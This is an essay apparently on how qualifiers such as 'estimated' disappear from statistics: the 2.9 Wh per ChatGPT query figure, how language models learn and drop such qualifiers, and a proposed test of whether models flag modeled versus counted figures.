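One began with a remark about money. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. The story, which the Daily Times carried, was about computing bills and what they might do to Alphabet's profits. De Vries applied the ratio to electricity, using Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search:

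10 × 0.3 Wh = 3 Wh

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) traced this calculation and objected that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and that search engines had changed greatly since 2009. The Reuters story suggests a more basic objection, which is that a ratio of costs need not match a ratio of electricity use, because a chatbot's costs include the price of its chips.

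The other calculation began with servers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers containing 28,936 chips. De Vries put their electricity demand at 564 megawatt-hours a day, which works out to about 810 watts per chip around the clock. That is roughly the most such a server can draw. SemiAnalysis also estimated that ChatGPT handled 195 million requests a day, so

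564,000,000 Wh / 195,000,000 requests ≈ 2.9 Wh per request

De Vries presented this result as a maximum. It also depends on how much text the servers processed. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output per query. Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words, far longer than a typical answer.

The close agreement between 3 and 2.9 makes the figure look more reliable than it is. Neither calculation used a measurement from a machine that ran ChatGPT.

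### How a maximum became a fact

The IEA used the 2.9 Wh figure in its *Electricity 2024* report. In the copy on Open Legal Blog Archive, *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), the IEA introduces its own total for data centers with "We estimate", but gives the 2.9 Wh in parentheses, with no source and no sign that it was an upper limit. The IEA calculated that using ChatGPT for all 9 billion daily searches would take almost 10 TWh of additional electricity a year. At 2.9 Wh each, those searches would use 9.5 TWh a year in total. Subtracting the 0.3 Wh that each search already used leaves about 8.5 TWh of additional demand.

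News outlets picked up the figure from there. S&P Global reported that ChatGPT "requires 2.9 watt-hours" for a request. Gizmodo Australia restored the word "estimates" but credited the estimate to the IEA, which had only repeated it. A reader who traced the figure to the IEA would have little reason to look further, because the agency is respected.

Broadcast, a trade magazine for British television, stated the 2.9 Wh as fact and also reported that ChatGPT used 226.82 million kilowatt-hours a year to answer questions. The total follows from the magazine's other figures, which are 100 million weekly users asking 15 questions each:

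100 million × 15 / 7 × 365 × 2.9 Wh ≈ 226.82 million kWh

The five digits come from multiplying round numbers by an upper limit.

Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" to see how far the figure had spread, and classified 100 articles published by 11 April 2025. Fifty-three gave the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a search, and 22 others gave another precise number for a query. The team reports that these 75 articles repeated their figures without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source. Only five articles called for caution.

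The team seems to have put each article in a single category, so the count may have missed articles that gave a figure along with a warning. The survey is good evidence that readers rarely saw a qualifier, but it can't show who dropped it, because the team didn't check what each journalist had read.

Luccioni and colleagues describe a similar history for the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated 626,155 pounds of emissions for an automated search for the best model design, an unusually compute-intensive procedure. Their paper also included a training job that emitted 26 pounds. After one of them posted a table with the larger estimate on Twitter, news outlets dropped its scope and applied it to AI training in general. This didn't always overstate emissions. Meta later reported emissions for its Llama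 3 models that were more than 40 times the "five cars" figure.

### Later estimates and a measurement

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization, recalculated the energy of a typical query to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It assumed an answer of 500 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters, the numerical settings learned in training, to produce each token. Each parameter requires about two arithmetic operations, so the answer takes

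500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ operations

The chip that Epoch AI assumed can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. In practice it might reach 10% of that, so the query would occupy one chip for about a second. With its share of the server and the building, a chip can draw up to 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed average use of 70%:

1,500 W × 0.7 × 1 second = 1,050 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 Wh

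This is also a modeled estimate. Even the 100 billion is an estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o. Other plausible assumptions give results from about 0.1 to 4 Wh, and a query that includes 200 pages of text could take almost 40 Wh. Epoch AI's estimate is more useful than the older one mainly because readers can see and change each assumption.

Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the power drawn by the computers that run the Gemini chatbot, including idle ones, and added the overhead for cooling and power conversion. They divided the energy by the number of prompts and reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, ordinary processors and memory 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and building overhead 0.02 Wh each. The figure leaves out training, the user's own device and the networks outside the data center. The team got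 0.10 Wh when it counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centers.

This measured figure is calculated from averages, because no meter recorded the energy of individual prompts. Google runs several models behind Gemini. The team calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models from lowest to highest and found the one that served the middle prompt. The "median" is that model's average, so long and short answers from the same model count equally. It still makes sense to call the figure measured, since it comes from power readings and a count of prompts.

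OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He didn't explain how the company got the number or what it includes. The figure was therefore never labeled as measured or modeled, and even a careful journalist could not have added the label.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) later measured the energy use of open models, which anyone can download, by running them on the kind of software that commercial services use. Its figures cover only the chips, which account for 50–70% of a data center's power. Outsiders can't measure closed models such as ChatGPT this way, so Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates their energy use from the most similar open models.

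Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues modeled large, well-optimized services in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* and got a median of 0.31 Wh. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) gives 0.6 Wh for a reply to a 100-word message, but this includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. None of these figures comes from the servers of a working chatbot, so they aren't a direct check on Google's figure.

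| Energy per query | Source | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 Wh | de Vries | modeled, upper limit | ChatGPT in early 2023, all servers at full power |
| 0.3 Wh | Epoch AI | modeled | GPT-4o, 500-token answer, with data-center overhead |
| 0.34 Wh | Altman | not stated | "average" ChatGPT query |
| 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues | measured | median Gemini text prompt, May 2025, without training |
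| 0.31 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues | modeled | median query to a large, optimized service |
| 0.6 Wh | Ostrovsky | estimated | free chatbot, with a share of development energy |

The evidence now suggests that an ordinary text query uses well under 1 Wh. In 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that replacing all conventional searches with simple AI queries would take less than 4 TWh of electricity a year, down from the agency's estimate of almost 10 TWh two years earlier. The pages with the old figure are still online, though, and the new one could lead people to underestimate AI's energy use if it is repeated without the words "simple" and "text". The IEA notes that video generation and multi-step tasks by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy.

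### Qualifiers in science news and official statistics

Health research provides better evidence of where qualifiers disappear. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. 33% of the press releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the papers did, and 40% gave more direct advice. When a press release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. For more direct advice, the shares were 58% and 17%.

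Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the text that universities had sent to journalists. The comparison can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since a finding that tempts a press officer to exaggerate may also tempt a reporter. It also covers how strongly claims were worded, not whether numbers were counted or modeled. But numbers go through the same steps from paper to press release to news story, and a writer can cut "modeled" as easily as "may".

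The economist Charles Manski places the loss even earlier, with the agencies. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (2015), he criticized them for announcing figures such as economic growth and household income as single numbers, with little or no indication of possible error. He distinguished three sources of uncertainty. Early figures are provisional because they rest on incomplete data. Surveys miss people who don't respond, a problem that more time won't fix. And users may misunderstand what a statistic measures, as often happens with seasonal adjustment. Agencies discuss many of these problems in technical documents, but Manski complained that they leave them out of news releases, so people either take the numbers at face value or guess at the error.

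Writers can reasonably leave out such details, because a headline has room for only a few words and most readers of the IEA's news want to know whether data centers are using much more electricity. They are, according to both estimates that Our World in Data compares. Readers who want the method can look it up in the full report.

This works only if the short version leads to the source and the source explains the figure. For the 3 Wh claim, the news articles often named no source, and readers who reached the IEA's passage would have found no derivation. Lack of space was not the main problem, because "at most 2.9" is only two words longer than "2.9". Qualifiers don't seem to put journalists off, either. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, a 2016 follow-up by Sumner and colleagues, examined 534 press releases from scientific journals and found no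 sign that caveats reduced news coverage.

The defense is even weaker for a training set. A person can follow a link from a news story to the report behind it, but the software that extracts the story's text often removes the link. The report may be in the training set as a separate text, or it may be missing because it was behind a paywall or in a file the software couldn't read.

Chatbots already repeat the newer energy figures, and they too can drop qualifiers when they summarize. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) includes a question from someone who had asked Gemini or ChatGPT how much energy a query uses, and who retold the answer as about 0.24 Wh for Gemini and about 0.3 to 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT and Claude. Those numbers match Google's measurement, Epoch AI's modeled estimate and Altman's unexplained figure, but the retold answer puts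 "about" before all of them. It also gives Anthropic's Claude a range that appears to come from figures for ChatGPT.

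## What does a language model learn from text that mixes the two?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a text. A program shows the model a passage up to some point, compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the model to make that word a little more likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the aim of this stage as matching the distribution of language in a large body of text.

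If most writers leave the word "estimated" off a figure, as journalists did with the 3 watt-hour claim, a model that also leaves it off predicts their text well. This stage of training has no separate reward for describing a figure fully.

### A figure on 200 pages

Suppose a modeled figure appears on 200 pages, always in the same sentence, except that 30 pages put "an estimated" before the number and 170 don't. Let q be the probability the model gives to the qualifier at that point. Training tries to minimize the average penalty for wrong predictions, which is

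−[0.15 × log q + 0.85 × log(1 − q)]

The penalty is smallest where 0.15 / q = 0.85 / (1 − q), so q = 0.15. A model that fits these pages perfectly gives the qualifier a probability of 15%, its share of the pages.

How often a reader sees the qualifier also depends on how the software picks words. If it draws them at random according to the model's probabilities, about 15 answers in 100 will include "an estimated". If it always takes the likeliest word, which engineers call greedy decoding, none will. Between these lies a setting called temperature, which makes likely words likelier still when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them:

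0.15² / (0.15² + 0.85²) ≈ 0.03

The qualifier now appears in 3% of answers. The number is correct in every answer, so a test of value accuracy would not detect the missing qualifiers.

Greedy decoding can drop a qualifier even when most pages include one. Suppose 120 of the 200 pages qualify the figure, but in four equally common wordings that each begin with a different word. Each wording then has a probability of 15% and the bare number has 40%, so greedy decoding produces the bare number every time.

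Small experiments support the assumption that models match frequencies. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained four models on conflicting versions of the same facts. Each model then gave the two versions nearly equal probability, for example 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent rule, the correct ones got 44% to 49% of the probability. When the errors were random, the correct solutions got 59% in a model with 86 million parameters. Models may give less probability to errors that have no pattern to learn. A sentence that omits the qualifier still reads normally and has the right number, so it probably resembles the consistent errors more than the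 random ones. Krestnikov also found that shorter text gets slightly more probability, which would push the qualifier's probability a little below 15%.

The 200-page case is much simplified. Many of the 30 careful pages would be agency documents or technical reports, and a model can learn to associate careful wording with that kind of writing. It may then write "an estimated" more often for someone who asks like a statistician than for someone who asks casually. It may also have been trained on a methods page that explains the whole dataset without mentioning this figure, and could connect that explanation to the figure. Developers remove duplicate pages and give some sources more weight, and later training changes the probabilities again. When a chatbot searches the web, the wording of the page it finds may matter more than anything it learned earlier.

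For these reasons, 15% is not a forecast for any actual chatbot. The case shows only that a model can learn its training text perfectly and still drop most of the qualifiers. A direct test would compare how often web pages qualify particular figures with how often a model's answers do. No published study appears to have done this.

### Two versions of economic growth

The closest experiment concerns vintages, the successive published versions of a statistic. Statistical agencies publish a provisional figure for a quarter's economic growth and later revise it, sometimes by a lot. News stories mostly report the first figure, while databases and histories use the revised one, so a model's training text contains both, often without a date.

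In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had retained. They asked the model, which had no web access, for quarterly values of four US series: gross domestic product (GDP) growth, inflation, industrial production growth, and unemployment. They sent each query ten times and averaged the answers.

Claude recalled some series far more accurately than others. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for industrial production. Its estimates of GDP growth and industrial production followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings.

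For GDP, the team asked Claude once for the fully revised value and once for the value as first published. They then used regression to test which published values predicted its answers for 1980 to 2019. For both questions, adding the version they had not asked for to a regression that already included the requested one raised the share of variation explained by three to four percentage points. If Claude had recalled the requested version with only random error, the other version should not have improved the prediction.

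The team also calculated which weighted average of the two published values came closest to Claude's answers:

| Version requested | Weight on first-published value | Weight on revised value |
|---|---|---|
| Fully revised | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| First published | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Take a quarter that the government first put at 2.0% and later revised to 3.0%. With these weights, a request for the revised value gives

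0.41 × 2.0% + 0.59 × 3.0% ≈ 2.6%

and a request for the first-published value gives about 2.3%. The wording of the request moves the answer in the right direction, but neither result is a number that the government ever published. No status flag would be correct for it, because 2.6% is neither the provisional figure nor the revised one.

Crane and colleagues suggest that the blending arises because much of the training text doesn't make clear when it was written or which vintage it refers to. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they had no access to the training text.

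Other kinds of recall could also produce this regression result. Because the team averaged ten answers, the blend could arise if Claude gave the first-published value in some answers and the revised value in others. Claude may also have remembered neither number exactly, only that the economy was fairly strong that quarter. Both published values would still help predict its answers, because both measure the economy's strength. The shift in weights between the two requests suggests that Claude retained something about the separate versions, but it doesn't show that Claude stored two distinct numbers and then mixed them.

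No one appears to have repeated the blending test on a newer model. In the nearest later work, *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave seven open models from 2024 only the date of a quarter and asked whether first-published growth was above or below 2%. Six of the seven did better than models trained only on text from before each outcome, so those six remembered something about growth. The evidence shows that they remembered which years were strong, but too few years had quarters both above and below 2% to tell whether they also remembered individual quarters. That fits the idea of a general impression, although these models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, may remember less than a large commercial one.

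### Numbers for quarters that had not happened

Crane and colleagues also asked for values through 2027, although Claude's training data ended in April 2024. Claude supplied them all, and the charts show its answers for 2005 and 2027 on the same line.

Claude wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and its responses for future quarters showed the team that it had decided to forecast. The results therefore don't show that Claude presented forecasts as facts. In the team's first attempts, many responses gave a range or no answer, so they changed the prompt to require a single number and told Claude to estimate if it was unsure. A second language model then extracted one number from each response and discarded the rest, including any statement that the number was a forecast. Companies that use language models to fill in tables or databases often work this way, and their software can remove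 a status flag that the model wrote.

The experiment also shows that a language model can work out its own estimate when it can't recall a value. No agency produces this kind of figure, but a reader who sees only the number can't distinguish it from a published statistic.

To label a projection correctly, a model must know whether the actual figure was available yet, and Claude did not always know this. The team asked it to imagine the close of business on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, and to name the latest month for which the government had published data on each of 13 monthly indicators. For any one indicator, Claude seldom named a month whose data were still unpublished. But on 20.2% of days, there was at least one indicator for which more than half of its answers named an unpublished month. Claude also often treated an old release as the latest after a newer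 one had come out.

### Qualifiers in summaries

When a model summarizes a document, the document's qualifiers are in the prompt, so the summary shows whether the model drops qualifiers even when it doesn't have to recall them from training.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the group or quantity a finding applied to, changing a past-tense result into a present-tense fact, and turning a result into a recommendation. One trial found that a diabetes drug controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

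Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number was 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19 for Claude 2. The difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries and the originals fell just short of statistical significance. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds.

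Those models are now old, but later ones still change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 single-sentence research findings as news, and used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average human verdict better than a typical human rater's did, though the raters often disagreed with one another. The table gives the results for the largest model tested from each company. The last column is the difference between the other two.

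| Model | Certainty changed | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain, so language models do not always drop qualifiers. When it paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, however, most of its errors made them sound more certain. Changes also built up when a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. If chatbots' summaries become web pages that later chatbots summarize, a figure's qualifiers could gradually disappear in the same way.

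The 200-page case implies that greedy decoding should remove more qualifiers. Belem and colleagues found that it did, as certainty changed 9% to 20% more often under greedy decoding, mostly upward. But Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite. A temperature of 0, which is close to greedy decoding, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both may be right. When a model summarizes a text, the most likely next word is sometimes the source's own word, and greedy decoding would then keep the qualifier. The prediction is therefore more likely to hold for figures that a model recalls than for figures it reads in a prompt.

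Neither study counted words such as "modeled" or "projected" next to a number. Models may keep these words more often than other hedges when they shorten text. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), models that shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos dropped conversational hedges but largely kept formal ones, and "projected" is very formal. But "projected" and "modeled" are easier to drop than a hedging verb. A writer who cuts "may" from "may cause" has to change the verb, whereas "a projected 0.2%" becomes "0.2%" with no other edit.

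### Do ratings and tests reward the bare number?

After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through further training on human preferences. People choose the better of two responses, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses get high scores from the reward model.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs that preference training discourages expressions of uncertainty. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without preference training used phrases such as "I'm not sure" more often than phrases such as "I'm certain", while models with it did the reverse. The team also scored answers about capital cities with an open reward model. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. The human choices behind that reward model showed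 a much weaker preference, with uncertain wording in 4.47% of the responses people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected.

The penalty persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one Zhou's team had used. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to one that admitted doubt, though a good reward model should do the reverse. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

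Applied to the 200-page case, such a penalty could remove much of what was left. In the standard form of preference training, a difference in reward multiplies the odds between two wordings. The qualifier starts at odds of 15 to 85. If the reward triples the odds in favor of the bare number, they become 15 to 255, and the qualifier's probability falls to

15 / (15 + 255) ≈ 5.6%

The threefold factor is an illustration, because nobody has measured how a reward model responds to status flags. The experiments show a penalty for admitting doubt, and extending that penalty to words about how an agency produced a number is an inference. "I'm not sure" expresses the speaker's doubt, but a speaker can say "CDC's modeled estimate is 9.0%" with complete confidence. Raters might even prefer the second answer because it sounds well informed.

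Preference training could also favor bare numbers for a reason unrelated to doubt. Even when responses are equally correct, annotators tend to choose those to which a model without preference training assigns high probability, according to research summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) links this preference for familiar text to the finding that chatbots write more predictably than the models they started from. If the bare number is the familiar wording, preference training would favor it whatever raters think of estimates. It would also favor the qualifier for figures that writers usually qualify, which would widen the differences in how often figures carry one.

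Tests that ask for short answers may also contribute to the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so developers who optimize for these tests train their models to guess. This explains why chatbots invent values, but it applies poorly to status flags, because "An estimated 9.0%" and "9.0%" would normally both be marked correct, as they would have been in the federal pilot on PLACES. Tests penalize the flag only if they demand a bare number. But they don't reward it either, so they do nothing to counter any other pressure toward short or familiar wording.

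### Could the model know and leave it out?

A simpler explanation for the missing flags may be that the model can identify a figure as modeled but leaves that out to keep the answer short. The chatbots in the federal pilot could, after all, explain the PLACES method when asked.

*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) provides some support. The researchers asked open models for statistics about counties, regions and companies, and also read the models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model uses to calculate its next word. A simple equation trained on those hidden states often estimated the statistics better than the models' written answers did, especially for less common ones such as overdue mortgages. For familiar ones such as population, the written answers were as good or better. A model can thus hold information that its answer doesn't reveal. But the study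 didn't test whether models distinguish measured counts from modeled estimates, and the researchers trained the equation on correct examples that the models didn't have when they answered.

Other results are hard to explain by brevity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blended first-published and revised growth figures even though the request specified the version and left plenty of room for reasoning. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original's certainty. In news rewriting, this cut the share of altered findings from 64.3% to 41.9% and removed the tilt toward greater certainty. If the models had been dropping qualifiers only to save space or to sound like journalists, the instruction should have fixed nearly all cases. Pradhan and Goley's probes are also evidence against deliberate omission.

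The omission affects readers even if brevity is the cause. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an AI system's answer to a trivia question or look it up. Nearly 90% relied on a plain statement, about as many as relied on one that included "I'm certain", so readers are likely to treat a number without a qualifier as firm.

Asking a chatbot afterward whether its figure was counted or modeled prompts it to look for the answer, so its reply can't show whether it already knew and was only being brief. A more informative test would give the model room for a longer answer, without mentioning estimates, and compare two modeled figures that writers treat differently. News reports usually call WHO's excess deaths an estimate, but they usually stated the 2.9 watt-hours per ChatGPT query as a fact. If the model knows the status of both, its longer answers should call both estimates,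 but not registered deaths or other counts. If it has learned the habits of its training text, it should call the excess deaths an estimate but still state the watt-hours as fact, however long the answer.

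## How can the behaviour be tested?

A test can start from published databases, because agencies have already recorded how they produced many of their figures. The test's designers turn a database entry into an ordinary question, such as how many people died in a county in 2022, and use the agency's status code as the answer key. They then check whether the model's number is right and whether a reader could tell from the answer how the agency produced the figure.

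### Figures with a known status

Test designers can take labels from existing codes, such as E for estimated and F for forecast. Measured counts can come from registered deaths and federal payments, modeled estimates from PLACES, and projections from the last columns of an IMF growth table. But these figures differ in more than status. A model with no information about statistical methods could score well on them by calling every percentage an estimate and stating every whole number plainly. The test therefore also needs cases where agencies produced figures for the same quantity in different ways.

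Unemployment rates are a good source of test cases. The World Bank publishes two series, both from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor. One is titled *Unemployment, total (% of total labor force) (modeled ILO estimate)*, and the other is labeled "national estimate".

Most figures in the national series are survey estimates, so it would be a mistake to treat the series as counts. "National" means that the figure came from the country itself. Our World in Data's *Comparison of labor estimates* (2026) includes the ILO's description of household surveys as generally the best source for unemployment rates. Interviewers ask a sample of people whether they are out of work, available and looking for a job. Employment offices do count people, but only the "registered unemployed", which leaves out anyone who looks for work without signing up.

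The title of the modeled series is misleading in the other direction, because a number in it can be an ordinary survey result. Our World in Data's *Unemployment rate* (2025) explains that the series combines rates that countries reported with values that the ILO imputed where reports were missing. The ILO warns that the imputed values aren't based on national data and shouldn't be used to rank countries.

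Our World in Data's *Availability of unemployment estimates by source* (2026) compares the two series for each country and year, and treats values less than 0.1 percentage points apart as the same. Designers could use it to choose items:

| Comparison | Likely status of the "modeled" value | Use in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Same value in both series | survey estimate | shows whether the model relies on the title alone |
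| Different values | adjusted or modeled | the number in the answer shows which series the model used |
| Modeled series only | imputed | clearest example of a modeled figure |
| National series only | none published | survey estimate with no modeled alternative |

The statuses in the table are inferences, because two values can agree by chance. Designers should check each item against the ILO's own records before using it.

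### Pairs that differ only in the code

With real figures it is hard to know what a model reacted to. A stricter test uses a table about an invented place, so that memory can't help, and changes only the status code:

| Version | District | Year | Deaths | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | Norvale | 2023 | 412 | A |
| Estimated | Norvale | 2023 | 412 | E |

The model sees only the last four columns of one row, with a key explaining that A means counted from death certificates and E means estimated by a statistical model. The key is needed because official databases use A for any "normal" value, including survey results. The question is how many people died in Norvale in 2023. "412" is a good answer if the figure is marked A, but if it is marked E, the answer should be "an estimated 412".

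A model passes the pair only if it flags the estimated version and does not flag the counted one. A model that ignores the code and adds "estimated" at random with probability p passes with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%. A model that flags everything passes no pairs.

Such pairs have revealed a flaw in a fact-checking model. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to judge claims about numbers against written evidence. The model accepted 96% of the true claims in their original wording, but when the researchers altered the numbers to make the same claims false, it rejected only 9% of them. It had learned what a true claim looks like instead of comparing the numbers, and a test of only unaltered claims could have missed this.

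Other researchers have edited the information around a number. *SleuthBench* (2026) corrupted a set of values in some of its tables, added a column marking the affected rows, and asked the model to find the marker. *Signal or Spurious Cue?* (2026) randomized the country label on survey records and gave five models the same prompts with the same labels. It had to replace its results for five of seven questions because of a wording problem, so it is worth trying the questions on a few items first. Neither paper tested whether a model mentions a marker when the user has asked about something else, which is the situation that matters here.

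### Memory, tables and web search

Designers should ask about real figures in three conditions, because a missing flag means something different in each. When a model answers from memory, the test shows what it retained from training. When the prompt includes the table with its codes, a model that omits the flag can't have done so for lack of information. When the model searches the web, the test is closest to what people get from a chatbot, but the result depends partly on whether the model opens the agency's methods page or a news story that omits the label. Saving the pages the model opens lets designers tell whether it dropped the label or never saw it.

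In each condition, the test should include two kinds of question. The first asks only for a figure, such as the share of adults in a county who have asthma, and shows whether the language model mentions, without being asked, whether the figure was counted or modeled. The second adds, "Did anyone count this, or did a statistical model produce it?" The two belong in separate chats, because the added question reveals what the test is about.

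Suppose a model identifies 54 of 60 modeled figures (90%) when asked directly, but flags only 30 of the 60 (50%) when the user asks just for the number. Teaching it more about statistical methods could fix at most the 10% it fails to identify. The 40-point gap arises because the model doesn't recall the method or doesn't mention it.

### Scoring the answers

Four numbers summarize the results in each condition:

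value accuracy = answers with the right number / all questions

share of modeled figures flagged = modeled figures flagged / all modeled figures

share of counts wrongly flagged = counts flagged / all counts

balanced accuracy = (share of modeled figures flagged + share of counts not flagged) / 2

Balanced accuracy is a measure of status accuracy that doesn't reward blanket hedging, or calling every figure an estimate. Take a test with 60 modeled figures and 40 counts:

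| Model's behavior | Modeled figures flagged | Counts wrongly flagged | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60% | 50% |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Flags selectively | 45 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 79% | 80% |

The selective model flags 75% of the modeled figures and correctly leaves 85% of the counts unflagged, so its balanced accuracy is (75% + 85%) / 2 = 80%. The model that flags everything has a plain accuracy of 60% only because 60 of the 100 figures are modeled. If 90 were modeled, its plain accuracy would be 90%, but its balanced accuracy would still be 50%. The choice of score matters even more if developers use the score as a training reward.

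A hundred questions give only a rough result. The standard error of the 80% is

½ × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 40) ≈ 0.04

so the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With ten times as many questions, the margin would shrink from about 8 points to 2.5.

The designers also have to decide which words count as a flag. "Estimated", "modeled" and "projected" should count, but "about" should not. A finer version of the test would require the model to name the correct kind of figure, such as "survey estimate" or "modeled". Balanced accuracy is then the share of correct labels for each kind, averaged across the kinds. With four kinds, a model that always gives the same label scores 25%.

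A model sometimes gives the wrong number but the right status (modeled or measured), for instance by calling 8.2% CDC's modeled estimate when that estimate is 9.0%. It makes sense to score the status in every answer that contains a number, and to report separately how many answers got both the number and the status right. If the designers scored status only where the number was correct, famous figures would dominate the result in the memory condition, and the model may be unusually familiar with the status of those figures too.

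Refusals should be counted separately. *SimpleQA Verified* reports Epoch AI's runs of a 1,000-question test of factual recall. With no added instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, after trying nine wordings on 12 models, Epoch AI began adding an instruction not to abstain. A status test could add a similar instruction, but it must not require the model to give only a number.

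### What existing benchmarks measure

A lack of statistical knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. The best models score about 90% on the foundational questions in *StatEval* (2025), which cover university-level probability, statistics and machine learning.

Short-answer tests such as *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) measure whether a model's answer is correct. Its questions have "single indisputable answers", according to *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses the test, and graders mark each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro answering from memory, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With search and other tools, models get nearly everything right. The memory questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also ask for a short answer, such as a name or number, that Wikipedia supports. A model would presumably earn nothing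 extra on any of these tests for saying whether a number is a modeled estimate or a measured count.

Numerical fact-checking tests whether a number agrees with the evidence. Even large commercial models made mistakes on Aarnes and Setty's altered claims. GPT-5.4 Pro correctly rejected 74.0% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.9%. These averages understate how well the models compare numbers, because about a fifth of the claims had the number replaced by "#" symbols. The researchers expected the models to call these claims false, but GPT-5.4 Pro did so only 17% of the time. Without these claims, its average would be roughly 87%.

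How models treat qualifiers is more relevant to whether they tell estimates from counts. In an earlier version of the test, *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) rounded some numbers and added "about", so that "1,025 dollars" became "about 1000 dollars". The claims stayed true, so the expected verdict did not change. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of true claims as written but only 61% of these. Models do react to such wording, though here the reaction was a mistake.

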